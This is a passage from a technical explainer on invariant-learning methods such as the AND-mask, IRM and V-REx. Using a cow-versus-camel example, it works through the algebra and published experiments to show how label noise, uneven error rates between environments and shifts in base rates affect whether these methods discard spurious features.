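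### The AND-mask

The resulting rule, the AND-mask, computes a number mⱼ for each weight θⱼ at each training step:

mⱼ = 1 if |Σₑ sign(∂Lₑ/∂θⱼ)| ≥ τd, and mⱼ = 0 otherwise.

Here Lₑ is the error in environment e, d is the number of environments in the current batch, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the average gradient for the weight by mⱼ, so the weight either moves as it would under ERM or does not move. With τ = 0 the method is ERM, and with τ = 1 the weight moves only if all the signs agree. With 80 pictures and τ = 0.2, the signs have to add up to at least 16 in either direction, which means a split of at least 48 to 32.

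Even a threshold this low removes most noise. If 80 signs were coin flips, a margin of 16 or more would occur only about 9% of the time. Parascandolo and colleagues prove a general version of this for random gradients. As the number of environments d grows, the expected squared size of an ordinary step shrinks in proportion to 1/d, while that of a masked step shrinks exponentially for any threshold above zero.

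The mask leaves a blocked weight unchanged instead of pushing it towards zero, so a network whose random starting weights happen to respond to grass will go on responding to it. This may be why the mask worked most reliably when Parascandolo and colleagues combined it with a standard penalty on large weights.

### A model with one weight per feature

The warning about missing cows becomes easier to assess with numbers. Let y be +1 for the label "cow" and −1 for "camel", and let x be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The model's score is wx, with a single weight w, and the loss is the usual logarithmic one, ln(1 + e^(−ywx)). Its derivative with respect to w is

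−yx / (1 + e^(ywx)).

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether the feature matches the label. Images where they match push the weight up, and the rest push it down. The agreement that the mask compares with τ is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches.

For grass with 20% exceptions, the agreement is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For the cow's shape, coded +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, the only exceptions are wrong labels. If a fraction q of the labels are wrong, the agreement is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. The mask drops grass and keeps the cow if

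0.6 < τ ≤ 1 − 2q,

which is possible only if q is below 20%. With 10% wrong labels, any τ above 0.6 and up to 0.8 will do. With 25% wrong labels, the cow's agreement is 0.5, so a threshold low enough to admit the cow also admits grass, and a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 admits grass alone.

This calculation assumes that grass still matches 80% of the recorded labels, errors included. Whether that holds depends on the kind of error. If someone collects "cow" pictures with a web search and the results include empty pastures, the wrong labels match the grass and add to its agreement with the labels. If annotators make mistakes at random, regardless of the background, grass becomes less predictive too, and its agreement falls to 0.6 × (1 − 2q).

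| Wrong labels | Agreement for the cow | Agreement for grass, if it still matches 80% of labels | Agreement for grass, if errors are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

When label errors are random, the cow always scores higher than the grass, so some threshold would work at any error rate below 50%. But the range of good thresholds moves down and narrows as the error rate rises, and someone who doesn't know the rate can easily choose a threshold outside that range. A threshold of 0.7 works for clean labels but blocks both the cow and the grass once more than 15% of labels are wrong.

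The numbers also depend on how the network represents a feature. In many networks, a unit outputs zero instead of −1 when its feature is absent. With x = 0 the derivative is zero, so the picture adds nothing to the sum of signs but still counts towards d. Among pictures labelled "cow", grass has an agreement of 0.8, because it is present in 80% of them and its derivative always has the same sign. If a fraction q of these pictures contain no cow, the cow's agreement is 1 − q, which equals that of grass when q is 20%, the same limit as before. This version is closest to the warning, because an empty pasture labelled "cow" lowers the agreement for the cow's weight, and enough such pictures make the mask block updates to that weight.

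Adding the camels back makes the problem worse. If half of all pictures show camels, the cow's shape is absent from half the batch, so its agreement cannot exceed 0.5. If 40% of all pictures show cows on grass and 10% show camels on grass, the agreement for grass is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A threshold of 0.7 would then block both features even if every label were correct.

The 0/1 version also shows a weak step in the original argument. The cow as a whole may be present in every cow picture, but a network has to recognize it from its parts, which are often not visible. If the face is visible in 70% of the cow pictures, a unit that responds to faces has an agreement of 0.7 across those pictures, which is lower than the agreement for grass.

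Small batches blur the threshold further. With the ±1 coding, 80 pictures and τ = 0.7, a weight changes only when at least 68 pictures push it in the same direction. Grass matches the label in 64 pictures on average, but by chance it matches in at least 68 in about one batch in six, so its weight still grows, but more slowly.

This model is simplified. In a deep network, no single weight represents grass, and the sign of a weight's gradient on a given image depends on the other weights and can change during training. The model shows why wrong labels can cause training to discard the cow's features, but its 20% limit is not a prediction for real networks.

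### Exceptions within a dataset and changes between datasets

The AND-mask can also use countries as its environments, but it then behaves quite differently. At first, grass predicts "cow" in both countries, so both gradients increase its weight and the mask allows the update. In the ±1 model, the first country's gradient reaches zero at w = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where green ground means an 80% chance of a cow. The second country's gradient reaches zero at ln 9 ≈ 2.20, or 90%. Between these values the gradients have opposite signs and the mask blocks further updates, so the finished model still relies on grass, at roughly the level suited to the first country. IRM is meant to reject grass on the same data. Requiring the countries' gradients to have the same sign is a much weaker condition than requiring the countries to have the same best classifier, and the AND-mask only gets rid of grass here if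 each picture is its own environment.

On Colored MNIST, any threshold on per-image agreement that removes colour would also remove the shape of the digit. A quarter of the labels are flipped, so shape has an agreement of 0.5 in the ±1 model, while colour matches 85% of the pooled training labels and has an agreement of 0.7. IRM's condition avoids this problem because labels are flipped equally often in both environments.

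*An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) raises the more basic objection that if each data point is its own environment, no environment has enough observations to show which relationships are spurious. This objection holds for methods such as IRM, which estimate a relationship inside each environment and then compare the estimates. The AND-mask avoids the problem by comparing only the directions of the gradients across pictures, so it can only tell common exceptions from rare ones. *ZIN* (2022), which also deals with data without environment labels, treats the direct causes of the label as the invariant features, so whether a feature is invariant or spurious does not depend on how many exceptions it has.

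### The spirals

Parascandolo and colleagues first tested the mask on artificial data where the right feature to learn was known. Each example has 34 numbers, two of which place it on one of two interlocking spirals. Which spiral it is on determines its class in every environment. The other 32 numbers are a shortcut. They hold a random vector specific to the environment, unchanged for one class and with its sign reversed for the other. The training data came from 32 environments with 1,280 examples each. In the test data every example has a new random shortcut, so a model that relies on shortcuts scores no better than chance.

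The shortcut is a straight boundary through the 32 numbers. It classifies all the pooled data perfectly, tolerates noise and is quick to learn, while the spirals need a complicated curved boundary. Networks with the usual safeguards against overfitting did no better than chance on the test. Neither did a method that tries to make the environments indistinguishable inside the network, because it could do that with the shortcuts alone. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, and it worked best at τ = 1. With everything else unchanged, ordinary training did not succeed until Parascandolo and colleagues raised the number of environments to 1,024.

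They also examined the gradients of an untrained network directly, scrambling either the spirals or the shortcuts to isolate the learning signal from the other. The average gradient had a correlation of about 0.4 with the spirals' signal, so that signal was present, but the shortcuts' signal was stronger. With τ near 1, most of the gradient components that got through the mask carried the spirals' signal.

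A later rerun makes the comparison less one-sided. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) repeated the task with 16 environments and chose each method's settings in two ways.

| Method | Test accuracy, settings chosen on training environments | Test accuracy, settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8% | 94.2% |
| IRM | 54.7% | 89.0% |
| AND-mask | 88.0% | 97.3% |

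The right-hand column is hard to reconcile with the original finding that ordinary training (ERM) needs 1,024 environments, since ERM reached 94.2% here with 16. The AND-mask's clearest advantage is in the left-hand column, the more realistic of the two, where it beat ERM by 42 points.

The spirals are also the best possible case for the mask, because the label always follows the spiral and so even the strictest threshold does no harm. In the cow example, the equivalent would be a dataset with no wrong labels in which every cow is fully visible.

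Shahtalebi and colleagues found that the mask is still fragile. If all n environments must agree and the signs are random, it blocks a weight's update with probability (2ⁿ − 2)/2ⁿ, which is 99.997% for 16 environments. They call the regions where weights get no update "dead zones". Training escapes them mainly through momentum, which keeps a weight moving in its recent direction, and without momentum the mask failed on the spirals. Results also varied with the starting weights and got worse when they added noise to the spirals' coordinates.

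Part of the trouble is that every sign counts equally, however small the gradient. A slight disturbance can flip the sign of a tiny gradient and block an update to a weight, even when the gradients from all the other environments agree. Equal counting does help when labels are wrong. A confident model has a very large gradient on a mislabelled picture. That gradient can outweigh those from many correctly labelled pictures in an average, but its sign counts no more than any other.

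Softer versions of the AND-mask replace its on-off rule with a sliding scale. Shahtalebi and colleagues' version scored 49.2% on the spirals in the harder setting, well below the mask it was meant to improve. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) still uses the idea. Its method for training one model on another's reasoning shrinks each update according to how much the gradients from different domains conflict, and it approaches the AND-mask as its threshold parameter grows.

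### New levels of a video game

The second test used CoinRun, a game that generates its levels automatically, with new scenery and layouts but the same physics and goals. Parascandolo and colleagues trained a strong player on the full range of levels and recorded its choices in 1,000 situations from each of 64 levels. They then trained a network to imitate these choices and tested it on 2,000 situations, each from a different new level. Each training step used one level as its environment, and the mask let a weight change only if its gradient had recently kept the same sign from level to level.

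After 1,024 trials of different settings for each method, the ten best runs with the mask, which used thresholds between 0.36 and 0.47, had lower test error than the ten best without it. This suggests that agreement can help on images with varied backgrounds, although the recorded choices came straight from the player and so had no annotator mistakes.

### Wrong labels: the good result and the warning

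Two experiments by Parascandolo and colleagues are more directly relevant to wrong labels. In both, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and treated every image as its own environment, with 80 images per batch.

In the first, they replaced all the training labels with random ones, so the network could only memorize individual images. Ordinary training did so. A threshold slightly above zero prevented it, as one would expect if most of the gradient signs are close to random. With the original labels, the network still learned and generalized at these low thresholds. As they raised the threshold further, training accuracy fell, and test accuracy fell more slowly until the two met. They take this as a sign that the mask was removing whatever did not generalize. But the fall in test accuracy means that a strict mask also removed useful features, even in a dataset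 with no added errors.

In the second experiment, they shuffled 25% of the training labels. About one in ten shuffled labels landed on the right class by chance, so roughly 22.5% of all labels were wrong. With ordinary training, test accuracy was good early on, then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels. With the AND-mask, test accuracy rose slowly but steadily. On the mislabelled images, the network trained with the mask matched the wrong labels less often than chance, because it was predicting the right ones.

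The network kept the features of the objects even though more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. This is consistent with the warning because the threshold was low. The best value was τ = 0.2, which in the ±1 model requires only 60% of the pictures to agree. The cow's shape would pass with up to 40% wrong labels, but so would any background that matches at least 60% of the labels, including grass at 80%. Removing that grass takes a τ above 0.6, which would also remove the cow's shape, since its agreement is only 0.55 with 22.5% wrong labels. In this model, no single threshold can keep the cow and remove the grass once label errors are frequent enough and leave the grass's match with the labels unchanged.

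The experiment could not have shown whether the network relied on grass. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a network that used backgrounds would have done well on them.

Averaging already provides some of the protection from label noise, so the comparison with a logical OR is too harsh. When many pictures push a weight the same way, their gradients add up, while scattered ones largely cancel. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) therefore predicts that a network will learn correctly labelled examples faster than mislabelled ones. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) supports this explanation with measurements showing that gradients from correctly labelled examples were better aligned with each other. This explains why ordinary training starts well on the shuffled labels. A loose mask mainly prevents the later stage, when the network has fitted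 the shared patterns and begins to memorize. Grass is also a widely shared pattern, so neither averaging nor a loose mask suppresses it.

The benefit of another agreement rule also depends on its threshold. In *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024) compare the gradients of whole batches and skip the update if the angle between them is too wide. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they made 60% of the labels wrong, and the rule raised accuracy from 20% to 39%. With clean labels, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points. The best threshold for noisy labels required the angle between gradients to be only slightly smaller than a right angle, and the benefit disappeared when they loosened the threshold further.

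They also tried labels from human annotators, 40.2% of which were wrong. People make systematic mistakes, so these errors resemble the empty pastures labelled "cow" more than randomly shuffled labels do. Accuracy still rose, from 52.1% to 61.4%. But the rule accepts or rejects a batch's gradient as a whole, so it can't block updates to the weights for grass while allowing updates to those for the cow.

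## When labels are wrong more often in one environment than in another

Unlike the AND-mask, IRM and V-REx can tolerate frequent wrong labels, but only if the share of wrong labels is the same in every environment. Colored MNIST was designed to meet that requirement, but real photographs may not. If the annotators for one environment make more mistakes than those for another, the cow's shape fails the invariance condition, just as grass does.

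Suppose two countries each supply 1,000 pictures, half of cows and half of camels, with every animal in plain view. Annotators swap 5% of the labels at random in the first country and 20% in the second. Then P(label "cow" | cow shape) is 0.95 in the first and 0.80 in the second. This 15-point gap is wider than the 10-point gap that was meant to mark grass as a spurious feature in the original example.

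Whether invariance keeps or discards grass depends on where the labeling mistakes come from. Suppose grass matches at a fixed 85% in both countries, so only label quality differs.

Suppose the background depends on the actual animal rather than the label, with 85% of cows on grass and 85% of camels on sand, and the annotators' mistakes don't depend on the background. In the second country, 425 cows and 75 camels are then on grass. Annotators label 340 of those cows and 15 of those camels "cow", so 355 of the 500 pictures with grass, or 71%, are labeled "cow". The same calculation gives 81.5% for the first country.

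If grass depends on the recorded label, 85% of the pictures labelled "cow" show grass, whichever animal is in them. This can happen when the ground causes the labelling mistakes, for example when an annotator sees pasture around a blurred animal and guesses "cow". In Colored MNIST, too, the colour depends on the final label, after some labels have been flipped.

| Share of pictures labelled "cow" among those with | First country (5% wrong) | Second country (20% wrong) | Passes the condition? |
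|---|---|---|---|
| a cow-shaped animal | 95% | 80% | No |
| grass, if grass follows the animal | 81.5% | 71% | No |
| grass, if grass follows the recorded label | 85% | 85% | Yes |

When the grass depends on the animal, neither the animal's shape nor the ground satisfies the invariance condition. Using both does not help, because the ground adds no information about the label beyond what the shape provides. Only a predictor that uses no information from the picture satisfies the condition.

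When grass follows the recorded label, the ground is the only informative feature that passes the invariance test, so the method keeps the ground and discards the cow's features. The resulting model agrees with 85% of the labels in both countries. But it identifies the actual animal correctly in only 81.5% of the first country's pictures and 71% of the second's, and it classifies a cow on a beach as a camel. Ordinary training on the pooled pictures, with access to both features, does better here. It would produce a model that gives a cow on sand a 55% chance of the label "cow", which is correct by a narrow margin.

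ICP again reports nothing in either arrangement, because half the recorded labels are "cow" in each country.

### How the penalties shrink the cow's weight

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to a label and two features, each with the value +1 or −1. Its notation allows the shape's flip rate to differ between environments, but its worked examples use the same rate in every environment. Letting that rate differ is enough to produce a collapse.

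Let C be +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, let Y be the recorded label in the same coding, and let the model's score be aC with a single weight a. The average of CY is 1 − 2q when a fraction q of the labels are wrong, so it is 0.9 in the first country and 0.6 in the second. With half the squared error as the loss, the error in a country is

R = ½(a² − 2a(1 − 2q) + 1),

and the best weights for the two countries taken separately are 0.9 and 0.6. Multiplying the score by w and differentiating at w = 1 gives a(a − 0.9) in the first country and a(a − 0.6) in the second. The IRMv1 penalty is the sum of the squares:

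a²[(a − 0.9)² + (a − 0.6)²].

The bracket cannot be zero, because a cannot equal both 0.9 and 0.6, so the penalty is zero only at a = 0. The ordinary error term reliably rules out that empty model only if some informative predictor also has a penalty of zero. Here none does, so a large enough penalty weight λ always outweighs the error term.

The full objective, with errors and penalties added over both countries, is

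a² − 1.5a + 1 + λa²[(a − 0.9)² + (a − 0.6)²].

At λ = 0 the best weight is 0.75, halfway between the two countries' values. As λ grows, it falls to about 0.72 and stays there until λ reaches roughly 22. At that point the model that uses the cow's shape has an error of 0.44 and a weighted penalty of 0.53, for a total of 0.97. A model that gives the shape almost no weight has about the same total, nearly all of it error. Beyond λ ≈ 22.2 the second model has the lower total, and the best weight drops from 0.72 to 0.03 in one step.

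V-REx also moves a toward zero, but more smoothly. The two errors differ by 0.3a, so their variance is 0.0225a², which is also zero only at a = 0. Minimizing the V-REx objective gives a = 0.75/(1 + 0.0225β), where β is the penalty weight.

| Penalty weight (λ or β) | Best weight on the cow's shape, IRMv1 | Best weight on the cow's shape, V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
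| 22 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 23 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, found a similar jump to zero under IRMv1 when the unequal noise was in the features instead of the labels. They propose instead penalizing differences between environments in the correlation between output and label. That penalty would not preserve the cow's features here, because the correlation is 0.9a in one country and 0.6a in the other.

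Even with scores of only 0.03 for cows and −0.03 for camels, this one-feature model would classify every animal correctly, because the signs are right until a reaches exactly zero. In a real network, though, other inputs and accidental details would easily overwhelm such a small weight. The result also depends on where training starts. However large λ becomes, the IRMv1 objective has a local minimum near a = 0.72, separated from zero by a local maximum at about 0.4. Gradient descent that starts from an ordinarily trained model could settle in that minimum and keep the cow feature, while a run that starts from small weights would end near zero.

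### With grass in the model as well

Adding the ground as a second feature G, with weight b, confirms the two outcomes in the table of percentages. If grass follows the animal, the derivative is zero in both countries only when a = b = 0. If grass follows the recorded label, the condition for each country is

a² + b² + 1.4mab − ma − 0.7b = 0, with m = 0.9 and m = 0.6.

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves a(1.4b − 1) = 0. Setting b = 1/1.4 would require a² to be negative, so a must be zero, and b is then either 0 or 0.7. The error term is lower at 0.7, which gives a model that uses only the ground. V-REx selects the same model. Mixtures of the two features are only narrowly ruled out. If grass matched 86% of the labels instead of 85%, a mixture with a weight of 0.69 on grass and 0.13 on the cow would also satisfy IRMv1, though it would still classify a cow on sand as a camel.

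Suppose the share of recorded labels that grass matches rises from 80% in the first country to 90% in the second, instead of staying fixed, while the labels become less accurate. The cow is then a weaker clue in the second country and grass a stronger one, and the two changes can offset each other. IRMv1's penalty is zero for a mixture with a weight of 0.44 on the cow and 0.52 on grass, although neither feature passes alone. If the grass figures are reversed, both clues are weaker in the second country. A model that uses only the cow still fails, and the only nonzero solution has weights close to zero, with −0.07 on the cow and 0.09 on grass.

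### How much difference in label quality is too much

The half-squared error keeps the algebra short, but classifiers normally use the logarithmic loss. With that loss, a model given only the cow's shape jumps to near zero at a penalty weight of about 16. A model given only the ground, in the original pair of countries with 80% and 90%, did so at roughly 40. Any weight large enough to suppress the grass in those countries would therefore also suppress the cow's shape here. The hyperparameter search in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* sampled penalty weights between 100 and a million.

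Small differences in label quality do much less damage. If annotators got 5% and 7% of the labels wrong in the two environments, the jump for the cow would not come until the penalty weight reached about 600, leaving a wide range of weights that suppress the grass but not the cow. This is consistent with Arjovsky and colleagues' expectation that IRM should return an approximately invariant solution when the data follow an approximately invariant model. The outcome depends on whether the cow's link to the label varies less than the grass's link does, which nobody can determine from the labels without knowing which ones are wrong.

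IRM can reject grass only because it compares probabilities, and the same comparison makes it reject the cow's shape. A cow-shaped animal has a 95% chance of the label "cow" in one country and an 80% chance in the other. That difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the animal's name, because "cow" is the best answer in both countries. If IRM used the share of wrong answers as its error, the cow's shape would pass. But grass, at 80% and 90%, would pass too, because "green means cow" is also the best rule for the ground in both countries.

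### Why noise may change in regression but not here

IRM's theory allows for changing noise, which makes this failure easy to overlook. In the regression example, IRM found the right rule even though the noise in the target differed between environments. Under Arjovsky and colleagues' definition of a valid environment, the expected target given its direct causes must stay the same, but the variance around it may change within a finite range. They allow the variance to change because noise levels vary in real problems and do not affect the best prediction.

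In the regression, Y = X₁ + noise, and the noise averages zero whatever X₁ is. Doubling its variance scatters the points further from the line but leaves the line where it was. A flipped label can be written in the same form, as Y = C + N, where N is 0 for a correct label and −2C for a wrong one. But this N does not average zero. Given C, its mean is −2qC, so wrong labels always pull the expected label towards the middle:

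E[Y | C] = (1 − 2q)C,

which is 0.9C in the first country and 0.6C in the second. The line itself has changed slope. Kamath and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, where they observe that their two-bit problem falls outside IRM's main theorem because flipping signs is not independent additive noise.

When a label has only two values, flipping it at different rates always has this effect. The mean of Y given C determines the variance, which is 1 − (1 − 2q)², or 0.19 in the first country and 0.64 in the second. Noise can increase without changing the expected label if the label is a temperature or a price, but not if it is "cow" or "camel".

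V-REx had no such success with the regression example, and its errors there can be large. The weights on the target's effects should be zero, but in one such setting in the linear simulations of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, their average squared error was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting each environment's variance in Y from that environment's error did not fix the problem. With flipped labels, IRM loses this advantage, and both methods push the cow's weight to zero.

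The assumption appears more plainly in the dialogue between two fictional students that closes the IRM paper. One student argues that image classification is a causal problem, in which the label follows from the picture, as long as the annotation process is close to deterministic and "shared across environments". The second condition fails when two annotation teams have different error rates.

Later theory has mostly kept this assumption. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* requires the entire distribution of the label, given the invariant features, to be the same in every environment. *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data* (2024) is an exception. It covers binary labels and allows both the rule that produces them and its noise to vary between environments. In causal terms, this variation is an intervention on the label itself, which the original framework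 of Peters and colleagues rules out.

### Equal error rates

If both countries had 20% wrong labels, an image with a cow's shape would have an 80% chance of being labelled "cow" in each, and IRM and V-REx could keep shape as a feature without penalty. In Kamath and colleagues' examples modelled on Colored MNIST, where the flip rate is 25% in every environment, IRM gives a score of 0.5 for one class of digit and −0.5 for the other, which matches the formula's 1 − 2q in size.

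Wrong labels make ordinary training more likely to rely on grass, even when they are equally common in every environment. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) analyses a linear model with enough spare inputs to memorise any picture it cannot otherwise fit. A model that uses the animal's shape has to memorise only the mislabelled pictures, while one that uses the ground has to memorise every picture whose label doesn't match the ground. The difference between the two numbers of memorised pictures is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), where n is the total number of pictures, γ is how often the ground matches the true animal and η is the share of wrong labels.

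With 1,000 pictures and an 85% match, a model that relies on the ground has to memorise 150 more pictures than one that relies on shape if the labels are clean, but only 90 more if a fifth of them are wrong. If shape is also harder to learn, that reduction of 60 can be enough to make training favour the ground. Qiao and Low found that IRM and V-REx were robust to this kind of noise in synthetic tests, though the benefit did not clearly carry over to real benchmarks. Label noise can therefore be a reason to use an invariance method when it is spread evenly across environments, but the same amount concentrated in one environment is a reason to distrust the method.

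### Where uneven labels come from

People who run camera traps often label pictures in groups, which can make the labels on single frames wrong. A camera may fire several frames each time something moves, and the animal can walk out of view before the burst ends. *Survey techniques, detection probabilities, and the relative abundance of the carnivore guild* (2017), a survey of the Apostle Islands in Lake Superior, includes instructions for staff not to tag frames individually. If the first two images of a burst look blank and a deer appears in the last three, all five get the tag "Deer". This is sensible for counting visits by deer, but if someone later trains a classifier on the single frames, 40% of the labels from that burst will name an animal that is not in the picture.

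The error rate depends on how each project sets up its cameras. Beery and colleagues note that in Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of more than three million images from the African savanna, one species label sometimes covers as many as ten frames when the animal was present in only a few. Other projects use shorter bursts or a single image per trigger, and a single image cannot have this kind of error. A dataset that pooled such projects and treated each as an environment would therefore have more label errors in some environments than in others, even if everyone labeled carefully.

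Unlike the random swaps above, these errors run in one direction, so they break the condition only for pictures with no visible cow. Suppose one ranch takes single shots and has 500 pictures labelled "cow", all correct, and 500 labelled "empty". A second ranch has the same numbers but labels whole bursts at once, and 200 of its "cow" pictures show only ground. At both ranches, every picture with a visible cow is labelled "cow". When no cow is visible, the chance of the label "cow" is 0 at the first ranch and 200/700, or 29%, at the second. The cow's features fail the check because the chance of a "cow" label when they are absent differs between the ranches.

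Burst labels also tend to preserve the correlation between background and label. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) describes bursts of three to more than ten frames, taken within seconds of each other and with nearly identical backgrounds. A frame from which the cow has just walked away has the same grass and the same label as the frames before it. This is close to the case where grass follows the recorded label and an invariance method keeps the wrong feature. The study keeps each burst together when splitting the data into training and test sets, but it trains on every image as a separate example.

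Empty frames are common enough for this to matter. *Sequence Information Channel Concatenation for Improving Camera Trap Image Burst Classification* (2020) reports that about 75% of images in the largest public camera-trap dataset of the time were empty. It lists false triggers, cameras that wake too slowly, and animals leaving the frame among the causes. Many of those images will have been correctly marked as empty, so the share of images that are both empty and mislabeled is lower.

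Labels can also be wrong when one caption or catalogue entry is applied to every picture attached to it. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), which trains a model to recognize species across the tree of life, reports records with up to 10,000 camera-trap images under a single name. In some of these, the first frames might show a duck and later ones a swan or a goose, all labelled as duck. The paper drops records with more than 15 images and uses an animal detector to remove empty frames. In museum records, one entry for a frog could include photographs of both the specimen and its paper tag. Camera-trap and museum records thus differ in how often their labels are wrong and in what the mislabelled pictures show.

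Labels that depend on judgment vary with the people who supply them. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) applied IRM to online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. It added no artificial label noise because such ratings are already noisy, and it acknowledged that this noise was unlikely to be uniform. If the environments in such a dataset differ in who rated the comments, an abusive word could fail the invariance check because one group of raters was stricter.

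### Telling a wrong label from an unusual picture

Finding the wrong labels before looking for invariance is hard when the data come from several sources, and *Noise-Aware Generalization* (Wang, Liu and Plummer, 2025) shows why. Methods for cleaning labels usually flag pictures whose labels disagree with the predictions of a half-trained model. These can include a camel labelled "cow", but also a correctly labelled cow on a beach. Removing such cows discards evidence against using grass to identify cows.

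An existing method for cleaning labels did poorly on VLCS, a benchmark that combines four collections of photographs. The pictures it accepted as clean came mostly from one collection, LabelMe, and it treated most of another, SUN09, as noise. A collection can look badly labelled because it is harder to learn. Making the method relabel the same fraction of each collection improved results, but on VLCS they were still worse than with no cleaning at all. Comparing pictures across collections worked better.

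None of these experiments directly tests the case of 5% and 20%. Qiao and Low apply one noise level to a whole dataset, and Wang and colleagues use a single rate per dataset when they add wrong labels on purpose. Jin and colleagues vary the noise between environments, but they add it to the images rather than the labels. The jump at a penalty weight of 22 therefore comes from algebra on a one-feature model, and we don't yet know how sharply a deep network would follow it.

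## When cows are rarer or harder to see in one environment

The cow's features can fail the invariance condition even with perfect labels. Suppose a low, stocky outline is visible in 90% of cow photographs and 10% of camel photographs, whatever the region. A mixed region supplies 1,000 photographs, half of them of cows, and a camel region supplies another 1,000, a tenth of them of cows. The regions differ only in their base rate, the share of photographs that show cows.

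| | Mixed region | Camel region |
|---|---|---|
| Cows with the outline | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Camels with the outline | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 |
| Cows among animals with the outline | 90% | 50% |
| Cows among animals without it | 10% | 1.2% |

The chance that a stocky animal is a cow differs by 40 points between the regions, four times the gap that was meant to expose grass. Written as odds, the calculation is

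odds of a cow, given the outline = (0.9 / 0.1) × (number of cows / number of camels).

The factor 0.9/0.1 = 9 describes how the animals look and is the same everywhere. The ratio of cows to camels is 1:1 in the mixed region and 1:9 in the camel region, so multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9:1 and 1:1 that the animal is a cow.

A cue that every cow shows and no camel shows would not be affected, because extra camels could never produce a false match. Combining imperfect cues also helps. If a model had three cues as good as the outline, and they varied independently, an animal with all three would be a cow 99.9% of the time in the mixed region and 98.8% in the camel region. The failure would be concentrated in the 27% of pictures where the cues disagree, because an animal with only two of the three would be a cow 90% of the time in the mixed region and 50% in the camel region.

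Ignoring the picture does not satisfy the condition here either, because cows make up 50% of one region's pictures and 10% of the other's. If cows and camels look the same in both regions, no imperfect feature satisfies it.

V-REx and IRMv1 are more forgiving than the condition they stand in for. In a region where a share p of the pictures show cows, a model's average error is

p × (error on cows) + (1 − p) × (error on camels).

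If the model does equally well on both animals, this total is the same for every p, and V-REx has nothing to penalize. This is true of a model that relies on the outline, because it misjudges 10% of each animal. IRMv1's derivative also splits into a part for cows and a part for camels. Both parts are zero for a model that gives a 90% chance of a cow when the outline is present and 10% when it is absent. In the camel region this model overstates the chance of a cow whether or not the outline is present, but multiplying all its scores by the same factor would not reduce its loss. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can be zero for predictors that are not invariant. Here, that allows the model to keep using a feature of the cow. It would equally allow a model to use grass if the share of cows standing on grass were the same in both regions, and the share of camels were too.

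The reason cows are rare also matters. Suppose the camel region has less pasture. In both regions, 90% of the animals on grass and 10% of those on sand are cows, but grass appears in half of one region's pictures and a quarter of the other's. Cows then make up 50% and 30% of the pictures. The ground meets the condition, but the outline alone does not, because a stocky animal is a cow 90% of the time in the first region and 79% in the second. Using both together also meets the condition, because the ground accounts for the difference in base rates. The resulting model gives a stocky animal on grass a high probability of being a cow, but gives one on sand only a 50% probability.

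### Two kinds of invariance

The outline fails one stability requirement and meets another. The chance of a cow given the outline changes between regions, but the chance of the outline given a cow does not. The same distinction applies to any feature:

- The label given the features, P(Y | X), stays fixed. This is what the invariance condition requires.
- The features given the label, P(X | Y), stay fixed. Cows look alike everywhere, and so do camels, however many of each there are.

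A change in base rates breaks only the requirement on P(Y | X), while other changes break only the one on P(X | Y). Suppose fog turns 10% of the pictures in one region and 40% in another into brown smudges, and annotators label half of the smudges "cow" in both regions. If half of the clear pictures in each region show cows, smudges make up 10% of the pictures labelled "cow" in the first region and 40% in the second. The chance that a smudge is labelled "cow" is still 50% in both.

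| What differs between regions | Label given the animal's features | Features given the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cows are rarer but look the same | Changes, unless the cue is perfect | Stays fixed |
| More pictures are visibly blurred, and the labelling rule is the same | Stays fixed | Changes |
| Camels and cows are mistaken for each other more often | Changes | Changes |

Suppose each label's share is the same in every environment. Then, by Bayes' rule, if the distribution of the features given the label is the same across environments, so is the distribution of the label given the features. In Colored MNIST, the shares of labels and digits don't change between environments, so the digit's shape meets both requirements and the task doesn't show the difference between them. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that methods that match the features given the label could in principle solve the task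 as well as IRM, but add that these methods would fail if the mix of digits changed.

### Whether pictures cause labels or labels cause pictures

Researchers disagree about which kind of stability to expect in image classification. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) use the example of handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, so a classifier predicts the cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. They assume that the process by which a cause produces its effect carries no information about how common each cause is. On this view, P(X | Y) should stay fixed when the base rate changes, while P(Y | X) should change. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the diagnosis, observing that machine learning classifiers seemed to predict causes from effects more often than the reverse.

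Schölkopf and colleagues do not treat a change in P(Y | X) as a reason to discard a feature. If the new base rate is known, Bayes' rule gives the new prediction. For the outline, we multiply the new odds of 1:9 by the same factor of 9. The outline is as informative about the animal as before, so a method that drops it loses good evidence.

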